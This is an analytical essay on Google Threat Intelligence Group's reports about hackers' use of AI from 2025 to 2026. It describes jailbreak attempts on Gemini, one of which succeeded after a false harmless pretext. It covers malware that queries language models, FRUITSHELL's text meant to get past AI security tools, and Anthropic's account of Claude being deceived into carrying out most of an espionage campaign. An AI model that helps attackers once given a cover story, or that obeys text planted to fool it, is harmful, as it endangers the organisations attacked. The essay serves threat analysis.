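# Google Threat Intelligence Group's evidence on whether AI helps cyber attackers

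## What Google's analysts can see, and what they found in January 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the part of Google that tracks state-backed and criminal hackers. It combines Google's older Threat Analysis Group with the intelligence arm of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Since January 2025 GTIG has published a series of reports on how hackers use artificial intelligence, and people cite them on both sides of a dispute about whether advanced AI models give cyber attackers meaningful help. The first report described hackers who worked faster with AI but did nothing new with it. By May 2026, GTIG had reported a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, which it believed an AI model had helped to develop (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

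GTIG draws on three sources. The first is Gemini, Google's AI model and chatbot, where analysts can read what suspected hackers type and what the model answers. The second is Mandiant's incident response work, in which investigators enter a victim's network after a break-in and reconstruct what the intruder did. Joyce's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025), a newsletter for security executives, reports that Mandiant's yearly review drew on more than 450,000 hours of such investigations in 2024. The third is GTIG's own tracking of hacking groups, their malware, their servers and the forums where criminals trade. These sources cover different parts of an attack. Chat records rarely show what an attacker did with Gemini's answer, and investigators on a victim's network can seldom tell whether a chatbot helped.

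The January 2025 report drew its main conclusions from the Gemini chat records. It included only a little material from elsewhere, such as North Korean workers' accounts on other companies' writing tools and forum advertisements for "uncensored" chatbots. GTIG did not base an update on what it called the broader threat landscape until November 2025.

### The January 2025 study

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) started from hackers its analysts already knew. GTIG tracks known groups through technical signals, such as the infrastructure they use, and it matched those signals against activity on Google's platforms to find Gemini users it could tie to particular governments. Analysts then reviewed those users' prompts, with help from a language model, to see what the hackers wanted and whether any of it amounted to a new kind of attack. The study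 covered the Gemini web application. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the research ran over the course of 2024.

Security companies call a state-backed hacking group an advanced persistent threat, or APT, and often give it a number. GTIG found APT groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, and gave details for four of those countries.

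| State | Groups using Gemini | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | Research on defence organisations and experts, publicly known software flaws, text for phishing, translation |
| China | over 20 | Research on targets, scripts, fixing faulty code, getting deeper into a network after the first break-in |
| North Korea | nine | Free web hosting, research on targets, malware code, job applications |
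| Russia | three | Rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code |

Iranian hackers used the tool the most, although GTIG counted about twice as many Chinese groups, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how much each country used it. One Iranian group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. GTIG published group counts and percentages but not the total number of prompts, so Iranian use could have been dozens of requests or many thousands.

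Russian groups made little use of Gemini, and most of that use looked harmless. GTIG said the reasons for the low use were unclear. The groups might have avoided Western platforms for fear of monitoring, had Russian models or models on their own machines, or preferred another Western company's product. The low figure covers only Gemini, so under any of these explanations Russian hackers may have been using AI a good deal elsewhere.

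Most of the requests were mundane. GTIG compared the Chinese users to "an IT admin seeking to streamline, troubleshoot, or automate their tasks". One Chinese group asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network, and how to find the addresses of its administrators. North Korean users asked about average salaries and had Gemini draft cover letters, which GTIG connected to the regime's scheme for placing workers under false identities at Western firms. From anyone else these would be ordinary questions, and it was the identity of the person asking that made them evidence. (GTIG also studied propagandists, three quarters of whose prompts came from Iran, but their work targets public opinion and has little bearing on break-ins.)

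Gemini refused some of the hackers' requests. GTIG saw a handful of jailbreak attempts, which use prompts written to get a model past its safety training. All of them relied on text copied from public websites, and all failed. One group pasted in one of these prompts and asked for a program to knock websites offline with junk traffic. Gemini declined, and the group abandoned the session. Requests for help with phishing Gmail users, stealing data from the Chrome browser and getting around Google's account checks also failed.

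Many requests succeeded, though. Gemini gave one North Korean group short pieces of code for detecting whether a program is running inside a virtual machine, a check that malware authors use to hide from analysts' test systems. GTIG called the code simple, and it probably was, but providing it seems at odds with GTIG's statement that Gemini's safeguards restricted content that would enhance attackers' capabilities. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers can generate a lot of code that speeds up their operations without asking for anything a model would refuse.

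An experiment published the same week supports this. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, asked three leading models 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the sort an attacker might ask. The models complied at least 90% of the time, but the share of correct answers ranged from 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so wrong answers limited hackers more than refusals did at that date.

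GTIG concluded that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities", and that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". For skilled attackers, it compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security testers use to imitate attacks and that real attackers also use. For less skilled attackers, it described AI as a learning and productivity tool. According to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, the findings agreed with a report Microsoft and OpenAI issued a year earlier. That agreement lends the findings some support, although an AI company that studies its own users cannot see what hackers do on anyone else's models.

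### Productivity, novelty and uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than the same attacker would achieve without it. It can be a productivity gain, such as doing a known attack task faster, more cheaply or more often. It can also be a novel capability, which means doing something that the attacker, or any attacker, could not do before. Because productivity gains count as uplift, GTIG's phrase "no novel capabilities" does not mean "no uplift".

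GTIG could not tell from its data how much Gemini helped the hackers. Measuring that would take a record of their results and some idea of how they would have done without the model. In a few cases, it plainly helped very little. For example, when North Korean users asked about South Korean nuclear plants, Gemini returned facts that GTIG said anyone could easily find with an online search, so using it might have saved them a few minutes.

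The contrast between productivity and novelty also makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether a technique is new to the world, whether it is new to the attacker who asks for it, and whether total harm increases.

GTIG investigated whether the techniques were new to the world, and it has good evidence that they were not. The hackers asked about publicly reported flaws, existing malware and methods that others had published. Nothing in the prompts GTIG described would have surprised a competent defender.

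It is much harder to tell whether a technique was new to the particular attacker. A method that every expert knows can still be beyond the group that needs it. GTIG wrote that AI lets less skilled hackers adopt existing techniques more quickly. In The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece from later in 2025, GTIG described Chinese spies who seemed to need technical advice before they could continue a live intrusion. GTIG also argued that hackers could have got most of what AI gave them by other means, since they could always learn the skills the old way. That is true given enough time, but an intruder who is stuck inside someone else's network may not have it. The prompts alone don't show whether the spies would have solved the problem in an hour without AI or given up.

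Lukošiūtė and Swanda list these separately in their scheme for assessing risk, as "novelty" and a "broadened attacker base". They doubted that chat assistance broadened the base much, because a user needs some technical knowledge to ask the right questions and apply the answers.

Attackers can do more harm without using new techniques. The expected number of breaches is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, and the harm is the number of breaches multiplied by the average damage. Suppose a criminal crew makes 100 attempts a month and succeeds in 2% of them, which gives 2 breaches. If an AI model takes over the drafting and scripting, and the crew now makes 300 attempts a month with the same methods and success rate, the number of breaches triples to 6.

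The example assumes that AI speeds up the whole job, but often it will speed up only part of it. Suppose writing the message is a tenth of the work in each attempt, and a model takes over all of that writing. The crew can then make about 111 attempts instead of 100, and it gets 2.2 breaches instead of 2. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected that something similar was happening with phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. An industry group's count climbed gradually until March 2023, fell sharply when a provider of free web domains shut down, and then stayed roughly level. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing emails probably hadn't been what limited them. The pair also allowed that criminals might be adopting the technology slowly and that the rise was still to come.

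Even when attackers do manage more attempts, the extra volume may do limited damage, because defenders have built filters, patches and login checks for the techniques they know. A filter that recognises a phishing kit blocks the three-hundredth copy as easily as the first, and a patched server is as safe from ten attempts as from one. The extra attempts may also go to targets the crew had passed over as less promising. In the invented example, if tripling the attempts cuts the success rate from 2% to about 0.67%, the crew is back to 2 breaches a month. If so, a new technique is more worrying than extra volume, because no filter for it exists yet.

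Some of Google's other findings fit this argument. Google Cloud's researchers wrote in *Cloud Threat Horizons*, a report from the second half of 2025, that stolen credentials and badly configured systems remained the main ways into cloud networks, and that basic security was still the strongest defence. A second login check stops a thief with a stolen password whether or not AI helped to steal it. But the same finding means that many organisations lack these basics, and more attempts against them should mean more breaches. More attempts also weaken any defence that depends on a person looking at each alert. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in May 2025 that AI could help defenders more than attackers if it reliably took over the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, but he called that outcome "far from guaranteed".

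So the absorption argument holds where automatic defences are in place, and is weaker elsewhere. GTIG's January data do not include the number of attacks or their success rate, so they cannot show which situation was more common.

### How people used the finding in 2025

Google put the finding to political use on the day it came out. Its collection page, *AI and security* (2025), lists the research alongside recommendations for policymakers. In an accompanying article, *AI and the future of national security*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that attackers "haven't yet been able to use AI to develop novel capabilities" and concluded that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". He then asked for government support for American data centres, faster public purchasing of technology and closer cooperation on cyber defence.

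GTIG's evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The analysts wrote that they saw no indications of novel capabilities among the hackers they observed on Gemini, which is a weaker claim than saying that attackers had been unable to develop any. Whether defenders are ahead also depends on how often attacks succeed, which the study did not measure. Walker's article mentions Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two Chinese campaigns that broke into American telecommunications and infrastructure networks. Hackers who can do that with established methods can be ahead of defenders without any novel AI capability.

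Sandra Joyce, who runs Google Threat Intelligence, was more careful in a conference speech that Google published on 30 April 2025. She said that much of the discussion of AI and hacking "can feel overly alarmist", because GTIG had seen existing phases of attack become more efficient but had seen no fundamentally new ones. GTIG's report supports her well against warnings that AI had already produced new forms of attack. It is much less reassuring about the volume of attacks, since the analysts had written that AI lets attackers move "faster and at higher volume".

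That phrase is also a problem for Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who rated chat assistance to attackers a moderate risk partly because they thought it did not let attackers scale up dramatically. They cited GTIG mainly to show that state-backed groups were using chatbots, and GTIG's reporting is excellent evidence of that. The risk rating was their own judgement, since GTIG had published no figures for how much the volume of attacks had grown.

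In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited GTIG, Microsoft and OpenAI for the claim that AI was making existing operations more efficient but not yet producing fundamentally new attacks. He called the practical effects of frontier AI on cybersecurity "largely incremental for now", but warned that the balance could tip towards attackers, above all if AI systems came to run whole operations at machine speed, from first reconnaissance to final damage. GTIG's report supports his description of the present. He based his forecast on other grounds, chiefly the fast rise in models' scores on hacking tests during 2025 and the economics of running large models, though GTIG had also said it expected attackers to change their methods as new AI systems appeared. Withers also cautioned that public reporting has often lagged behind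 what states can do with a new technology. He expected the lag to be shorter with AI because private companies were doing most of the inventing.

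## Malware that calls a language model, and the limits of one provider's view

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) changed its assessment, writing that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". This malware uses a language model while it runs. It sends a written request to the model over the internet, receives code or commands in reply, and runs them. Ordinary malware carries its instructions inside it, and antivirus products recognise known programs partly by stretches of their code. In principle, each copy of the new malware can look or behave differently, and the file on the victim's computer contains less for a scanner to recognise.

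Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that GTIG's analysts found one of the programs by searching VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus scanners to check. GTIG therefore did not get this finding from Gemini chats alone.

### Five malware families

GTIG listed five families of malware and gave each a status.

| Family | What it does | Where AI comes in | Status |
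|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Runs a decoy installer and tries to spread to other drives | Gemini rewrites its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Encrypts files for ransom | A model writes its scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | An open model writes its commands | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' login tokens | AI tools already on the victim's machine look for more secrets | Observed in operations |
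| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a machine | It carries text meant to get past AI-based security products | Observed in operations |

PROMPTFLUX was the least finished of the five. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire code every hour, but some features, including a self-updating function, were switched off in the samples GTIG examined. GTIG said the malware could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. It did not tie PROMPTFLUX to a known group, though the file names suggested a financially motivated actor.

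Researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, built PROMPTLOCK as a demonstration, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to the school's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. The school then cited Google's findings as confirmation that attackers were creating similar malware, although its own prototype was one of Google's five examples.

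The best evidence for GTIG's claim is PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a Russian government group, used against Ukraine. GTIG said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The program poses as an image generator. While the user makes pictures, it sends fixed requests to Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It then runs the commands Qwen returns. These gather system information and copy office documents, and a programmer could have written them into the malware in a few lines. GTIG did not report how much APT28 stole this way, or whether the model's commands worked better than fixed ones would have.

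The word "deploying" is therefore accurate for three families, but one of them, FRUITSHELL, does not call a model. The feature that made headlines, malware's ability to rewrite itself to escape detection, belonged to PROMPTFLUX, which nobody had used on a victim. GTIG's summary attributed both self-rewriting and command-writing to "these tools", so a reader could easily conclude that Russian hackers had self-rewriting malware.

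Google's summaries, published the same day, were more cautious. Joyce wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and Google (2025) described them in an announcement as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". This wording fits the five families as a group better than GTIG's does. GTIG also repeated after several case studies in the full report that hackers were using Gemini for productivity and not for novel capabilities.

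Readers drew opposite conclusions from this. SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), while ITPro ran *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*. The AI-risk group CivAI argued in *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* that hackers had moved past using AI just to write code. That is true of APT28, but GTIG's case studies suggest that most of the hackers it watched were still using AI for code, research and text.

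The chat records in the same report attracted less notice but are better evidence about uplift. In January, every jailbreak attempt that GTIG described had failed. In this later report, a Chinese group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already compromised. Gemini refused at first, but provided useful information after the group gave a false, harmless-sounding reason for asking. Another suspected Chinese group used Gemini to work on cloud systems and other technology it did not know well, so those methods were new to it.

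### How well the malware worked

O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, collected the views of several independent researchers who were unimpressed by the samples. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor". He cited the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins, who pointed out that PROMPTFLUX contains no method of evading antivirus software and requests one from Gemini. Gee said Gemini can't supply one either, so the malware doesn't work. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 noted that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. David Sancho of Trend Micro said that a call to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses Gemini, and that Google can stop such malware by disabling its access key.

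These points are very strong against PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG had already conceded was unfinished. They are weaker against the malware that hackers had used. If just over half of scanners detect QUIETVAULT, nearly half miss it, and a company doesn't run them all. Sancho's remedy does nothing about PROMPTSTEAL, which never contacts Google. Billy Leonard, GTIG's tech lead, told Axios that open models worried his team because, although Google can add safeguards to Gemini, hackers who download a model may be able to weaken its safeguards.

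Google's analysts and their critics disagreed less than the headlines suggest. Leonard said "this isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'", and John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that the malware was mostly experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". By mid-2025 a state-backed group was willing to use a language model in its spying tools, but GTIG did not show that this helped the group steal more data.

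### February 2026: productivity gains again

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) returned to the language it had used in January 2025. Its report of 12 February 2026, on the last quarter of 2025, described "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving them and developing malware. GTIG had not seen state-backed groups or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

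GTIG's later finding of "no breakthrough capabilities" is consistent with its November report because it applied a different test. Malware is novel if nobody has seen anything like it before, but a breakthrough has to change the danger that hackers pose in general. PROMPTSTEAL is novel but not a breakthrough. The change of test makes it harder to see a trend across the reports, because "no novel capabilities" and "no breakthrough capabilities" sound alike, though the later phrase rules out much less.

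GTIG reported one new program, HONESTCUE, that calls a model. It sends Gemini an innocent-looking programming request and uses the returned code to download and start other malware. The request doesn't reveal this purpose, so a model has little reason to refuse. GTIG thought one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing the idea.

Analysts could also now connect some Gemini use to attacks. A group GTIG tracks as UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it target all of those accounts with phishing. This is much better evidence than a chat record alone, because it shows that the group used its research in an attack. It still doesn't show how long the group would have needed to find the addresses by hand.

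In its February report, GTIG described growing interest among hackers in AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools, but wrote that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". Six days later, in Google's newsletter for security executives, Hultquist wrote that groups such as China's APT31 were using agentic capabilities to automate reconnaissance, though he also called this experimentation.

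Google's publications diverged further in March. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) said that during 2025 attackers had moved from experiments to "full operationalization" of AI. It also described FRUITSHELL as using AI to find and steal secrets, which does not match GTIG's description. Yet Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), its yearly review of break-ins, declined to call 2025 the year when "breaches were the direct result of AI". Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a shorter version for managers, again spoke of "productivity gains". Google's publications from these months can support either side of the dispute, so it matters which one a writer cites.

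### The campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile described the sort of operation that GTIG said it had not seen. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published eight days after GTIG's malware report, described a group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

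An operator began by entering a target. Software the hackers built split the attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several instances of Claude. The instances mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operator approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The hackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

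Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people needed at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic had first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.)

The 80 to 90% does not appear to include building the attack software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Claude's results also included credentials that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check them. Most of the tools were open-source programs, and Anthropic wrote that the custom software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".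 By GTIG's standard, this was therefore a productivity gain, but possibly a huge one, since Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Many security specialists doubted the account or wanted more detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, said that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that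 governments would regulate open models out of existence.

Outsiders cannot confirm the campaign without the missing indicators, but their absence is not evidence that it didn't happen. Anthropic's main claim was about how much of the work a model did, so the use of familiar techniques doesn't count against it. Easterly's question is harder to answer, because hackers have automated scanning and password-testing for decades without language models. Klein's figure of a team of ten is an estimate by Anthropic, whose product did the work, and the company published no comparison with an ordinary automated attack.

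Some commentators treated Google's and Anthropic's reports as confirming each other. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* described Anthropic's account as "dovetailing" with Google's research. Both companies' reports agree that hackers were giving AI a larger role, but GTIG had reported nothing like a campaign in which a model carried out most of the steps.

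GTIG could not see Claude's records. It might have learned of the campaign if a victim had hired Mandiant or if the hackers had reused servers its analysts were tracking. Even then, investigators would have found common open-source tools and perhaps little evidence that a model was operating them. GTIG could therefore have made its February statement honestly even if Anthropic's account is true.

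### What one provider can miss

Google can identify an operation from its chat records only if the hackers use Gemini, Google notices the account, and analysts connect it to a group or an attack. Careless hackers are more likely to meet these conditions. One Iranian group gave Gemini a script that contained the address and encryption key of its own control server, and GTIG used these details to disrupt the group's campaign. Hackers who buy stolen access to other people's AI accounts, a trade that GTIG described in February, are harder to identify.

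Discussing the Anthropic case, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system out of sight, and that she suspected this one wanted attention. If she is right that careful spies would build their own systems, AI companies are mostly catching the less careful ones.

Bans also change what a provider sees. Google disables the accounts it reports on and trains Gemini to refuse similar requests. These are sensible protections, but hackers who come back have learned what got them caught. If Google sees less misuse the following year, hackers may have given up on AI, switched to another model or learned to pass as ordinary programmers.

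GTIG's evidence is mixed on whether attackers have switched from mainstream AI models to underground ones. Leonard said that safeguards had "driven many to models available in the criminal underground". But Toni Gidwani, a GTIG manager, told MSSP Alert that forum users still relied on legitimate AI services. GTIG also investigated Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for hacking, and found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. So some criminals who thought they had stopped using mainstream companies' models were still using them. This is less reassuring about governments, which can afford to run their own models.

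A provider may see no novel operations even in a year when hackers carry out several. Suppose, for illustration, that hackers carry out ten in a year, and the provider has a 10% chance of seeing each one, independently of the others. The probability that it misses all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In roughly one such year out of three, the provider could truthfully report that it had seen nothing novel.

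If the provider reports no novel operations, someone who began by thinking that zero and ten were equally likely should put the chance of ten at about 26%. If there had been 50, the provider would have missed them all only about 0.5% of the time. A report of no novel capabilities is therefore good evidence against widespread novelty but poor evidence against a few cases. It is poorer still if the chances of detection are not independent, because a single group that ran all ten operations on its own computers could easily escape notice every time.

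Positive findings don't have this weakness, since one confirmed use of PROMPTSTEAL is enough to show that such malware exists. But neither kind of finding gives a rate. GTIG does not say how many operations it examined, how many involved AI, or how their results compared with those of similar operations without AI.

Outsiders can check some of GTIG's work. Hutchins could judge PROMPTFLUX because GTIG had explained how the malware worked, and registered users could get technical indicators with the February report. But nobody outside Google can read the Gemini chats, so readers have to trust GTIG's account of who asked for what and how often Gemini refused.

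Google also sells Gemini and security products. It benefits if customers believe that Gemini gives hackers little help, but also if they fear hackers who use AI. The page that carries the November report invites readers to book a product demonstration. These interests could bias GTIG's reports in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming that the threat is worse, or milder, than GTIG reports.

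Mandiant's work for victims is relevant to part of this argument, because Mandiant can investigate an attack on a victim's network whichever model the hackers used. It spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. Where it could establish how intruders got in, 32% of cases began with an exploit for a software flaw and 11% with a deceptive phone call or similar live conversation. It blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. Mandiant should have noticed if AI had given large numbers of hackers a new way in.

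They would be much less likely to notice ordinary uplift from AI. An exploit counts as an exploit whether or not a model wrote it, and Mandiant says that attackers use AI especially in the early phases of an attack, which often leave little trace on the victim's systems. The security company Volexity, quoted in The Stack, wrote that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence of LLM usage". Speed is also a poor sign of AI use. The median time before one criminal group passed its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, but Mandiant attributed this to closer cooperation between groups, often with automated delivery of the second group's malware. Mandiant's coverage is also partial. GTIG began tracking 83 hacking campaigns in 2025 and was still following older ones, but Mandiant had investigated incidents in only 35 campaigns.

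The complaint that Google sees only Gemini is a fair criticism of most of GTIG's January 2025 study, but only partly fair to the later reports, which also cover other companies' tools. PROMPTSTEAL used a Chinese model. A phishing kit called COINBAIT contained traces of Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites with AI. GTIG also found criminals hosting malicious instructions on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok, as well as Gemini.

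It remains partly fair because of how analysts search. They found PROMPTFLUX by looking for code that contacted Gemini, and wordy messages left in COINBAIT's code helped give it away. A hacker who runs a private model and tidies up its output leaves neither clue. But the wider search could turn up important cases, including the exploit GTIG reported in May 2026, which it did not think was made with Gemini.

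## AI-built exploits and automated attacks, May to November 2026

On 11 May 2026, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code or a procedure that gains access through a software flaw before the software's maker knows of the flaw or has a fix. GTIG's earlier reports had mostly described hackers asking AI about flaws that were already public. By November, GTIG was describing a system that wrote exploits and ran them against websites without supervision.

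### The zero-day exploit

Criminal hackers were planning a joint attack on a large number of systems at once. GTIG's analysts found that one of the hackers' exploits was a script that bypasses two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The script works only with a valid username and password. GTIG warned the tool's maker, and a patch followed.

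The analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and build the exploit for it. They pointed to the script, which had many explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score for the flaw.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weak evidence that a model found the flaw. A hacker who found the flaw by reading the source code and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit could have got the same notes, menus and invented score.

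GTIG also cited the type of flaw as evidence that AI had found it. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login code, which contradicted the rule that users must pass the second check. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss code that runs correctly but trusts something it shouldn't. Language models are better at comparing what a developer intended with what the code does. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but a patient person can make the same comparison, and anyone could read this tool's code.

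GTIG wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the hackers had made errors that probably got in their way. There is no known victim, and it is uncertain how much AI helped the hackers. If a model found the flaw, it gave them a zero-day they might not have found themselves. But hackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025, so they already had other ways of getting them.

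GTIG's Hultquist told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day the group could trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may well be right, but he is guessing about cases nobody has found.

The same report contains a less famous case that may be better evidence of uplift. GTIG saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG judged that the group's collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". This is one of the few places where GTIG estimated what hackers could have done without a model. By its estimate, AI made the group productive enough to maintain a collection it otherwise could not have. GTIG did not report what the group did with the collection.

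GTIG had also seen hackers use AI agents against real targets, which it had not seen as of February. A suspected Chinese group used two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The software stored information about the target's systems and used it to choose the next scanning tool. GTIG described reconnaissance and checks of weaknesses, but no successful break-in.

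### Credential theft in under six hours

GTIG's next report on AI misuse, published on 8 September, described an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. Prepared text files served as playbooks for scanning other organisations' systems and collecting login credentials. The agents fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses.

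The operation collected thousands of credentials, and the attacker planned, built and ran it in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that GTIG considered the agents' speed and independence significant, but not the techniques, which already existed.

Press accounts differ on whether AI agents also carried out the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says in its opening that they did, whereas SiliconANGLE says the attacker broke in and then assembled the agents. If SiliconANGLE is right, AI helped the attacker use the access but not gain it.

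ITPro also reports that the speed and scale are usually associated with larger groups with more resources. That would mean AI helped a small crew substantially. But nobody published how long the same job takes without AI, and criminals have long had ready-made scanners. Most of the time saved probably came from having agents build the system and repair it when something failed. Even so, six hours is short enough for the theft to be over before many organisations have looked at the first alert.

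However, GTIG had not seen hackers run a fully automated system that discovers zero-days and exploits them against real targets. One suspected Chinese espionage group had used Gemini to design an agent for scanning networks and other early intrusion work, but had got no further than trying to build it. Another ran open models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept AI companies from monitoring its prompts.

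Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that they had benefited. The assumption is sensible for planning a defence, but it adds little as evidence because "in some capacity" covers both a group that uses AI to translate its emails and one that uses it to automate its break-ins.

### The vulnerability statistics

GTIG had so far described individual cases, but on 30 September it published counts. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit software flaws. The Record's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that GTIG counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight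 months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

GTIG attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to n-days, which are publicly known flaws that usually have a patch but remain open on systems whose owners have not updated. After a company releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, use the changed code to find the flaw, write an exploit for it, and look for unpatched systems. This work takes skill and patience, and GTIG wrote that "it is possible" hackers were finding it easier or more efficient to automate it with AI than to discover new zero-days.

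*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives monthly averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days. Subtracting the zero-day average from the overall average gives the monthly average for n-days.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

On these rounded figures, n-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws a month. Their number nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by a little under 40%. This fits GTIG's explanation, but only if the average of 11 includes August, when hackers exploited 22 zero-days. Mascellino's wording suggests that it does. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, gives 11 as the average for the earlier months of 2026. If Otto is right, there were 99 zero-days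 by the end of August and only 42 n-days, or about five a month, and zero-days account for most of the increase. GTIG's statement that there was no "flood of new zero-days" fits Mascellino's reading better.

August was unusual whether or not the average includes it. If it does, the other seven months averaged about 9.4 zero-days, only slightly more than in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at that rate, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 3,000 months, so ordinary chance is a poor explanation. But zero-days may not appear independently, because one group can use several in a single campaign, and investigators who find one may look for others in the same product. One month of data isn't enough to show that the rate has changed permanently.

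The doubling of disclosures is stronger evidence of defenders' use of AI than of attackers', because people who disclose flaws are generally trying to get them fixed. Mascellino reports that half of the flaws GTIG judged likely to have been found by AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG attributed the generally higher risk of AI-found flaws largely to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems.

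Some of the growth may have little to do with AI. A handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the disclosures. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database also grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so the count was rising before the latest models existed. Flaws in AI software account for very little of the growth, since GTIG tracked only just over 1,500 of them in 2026.

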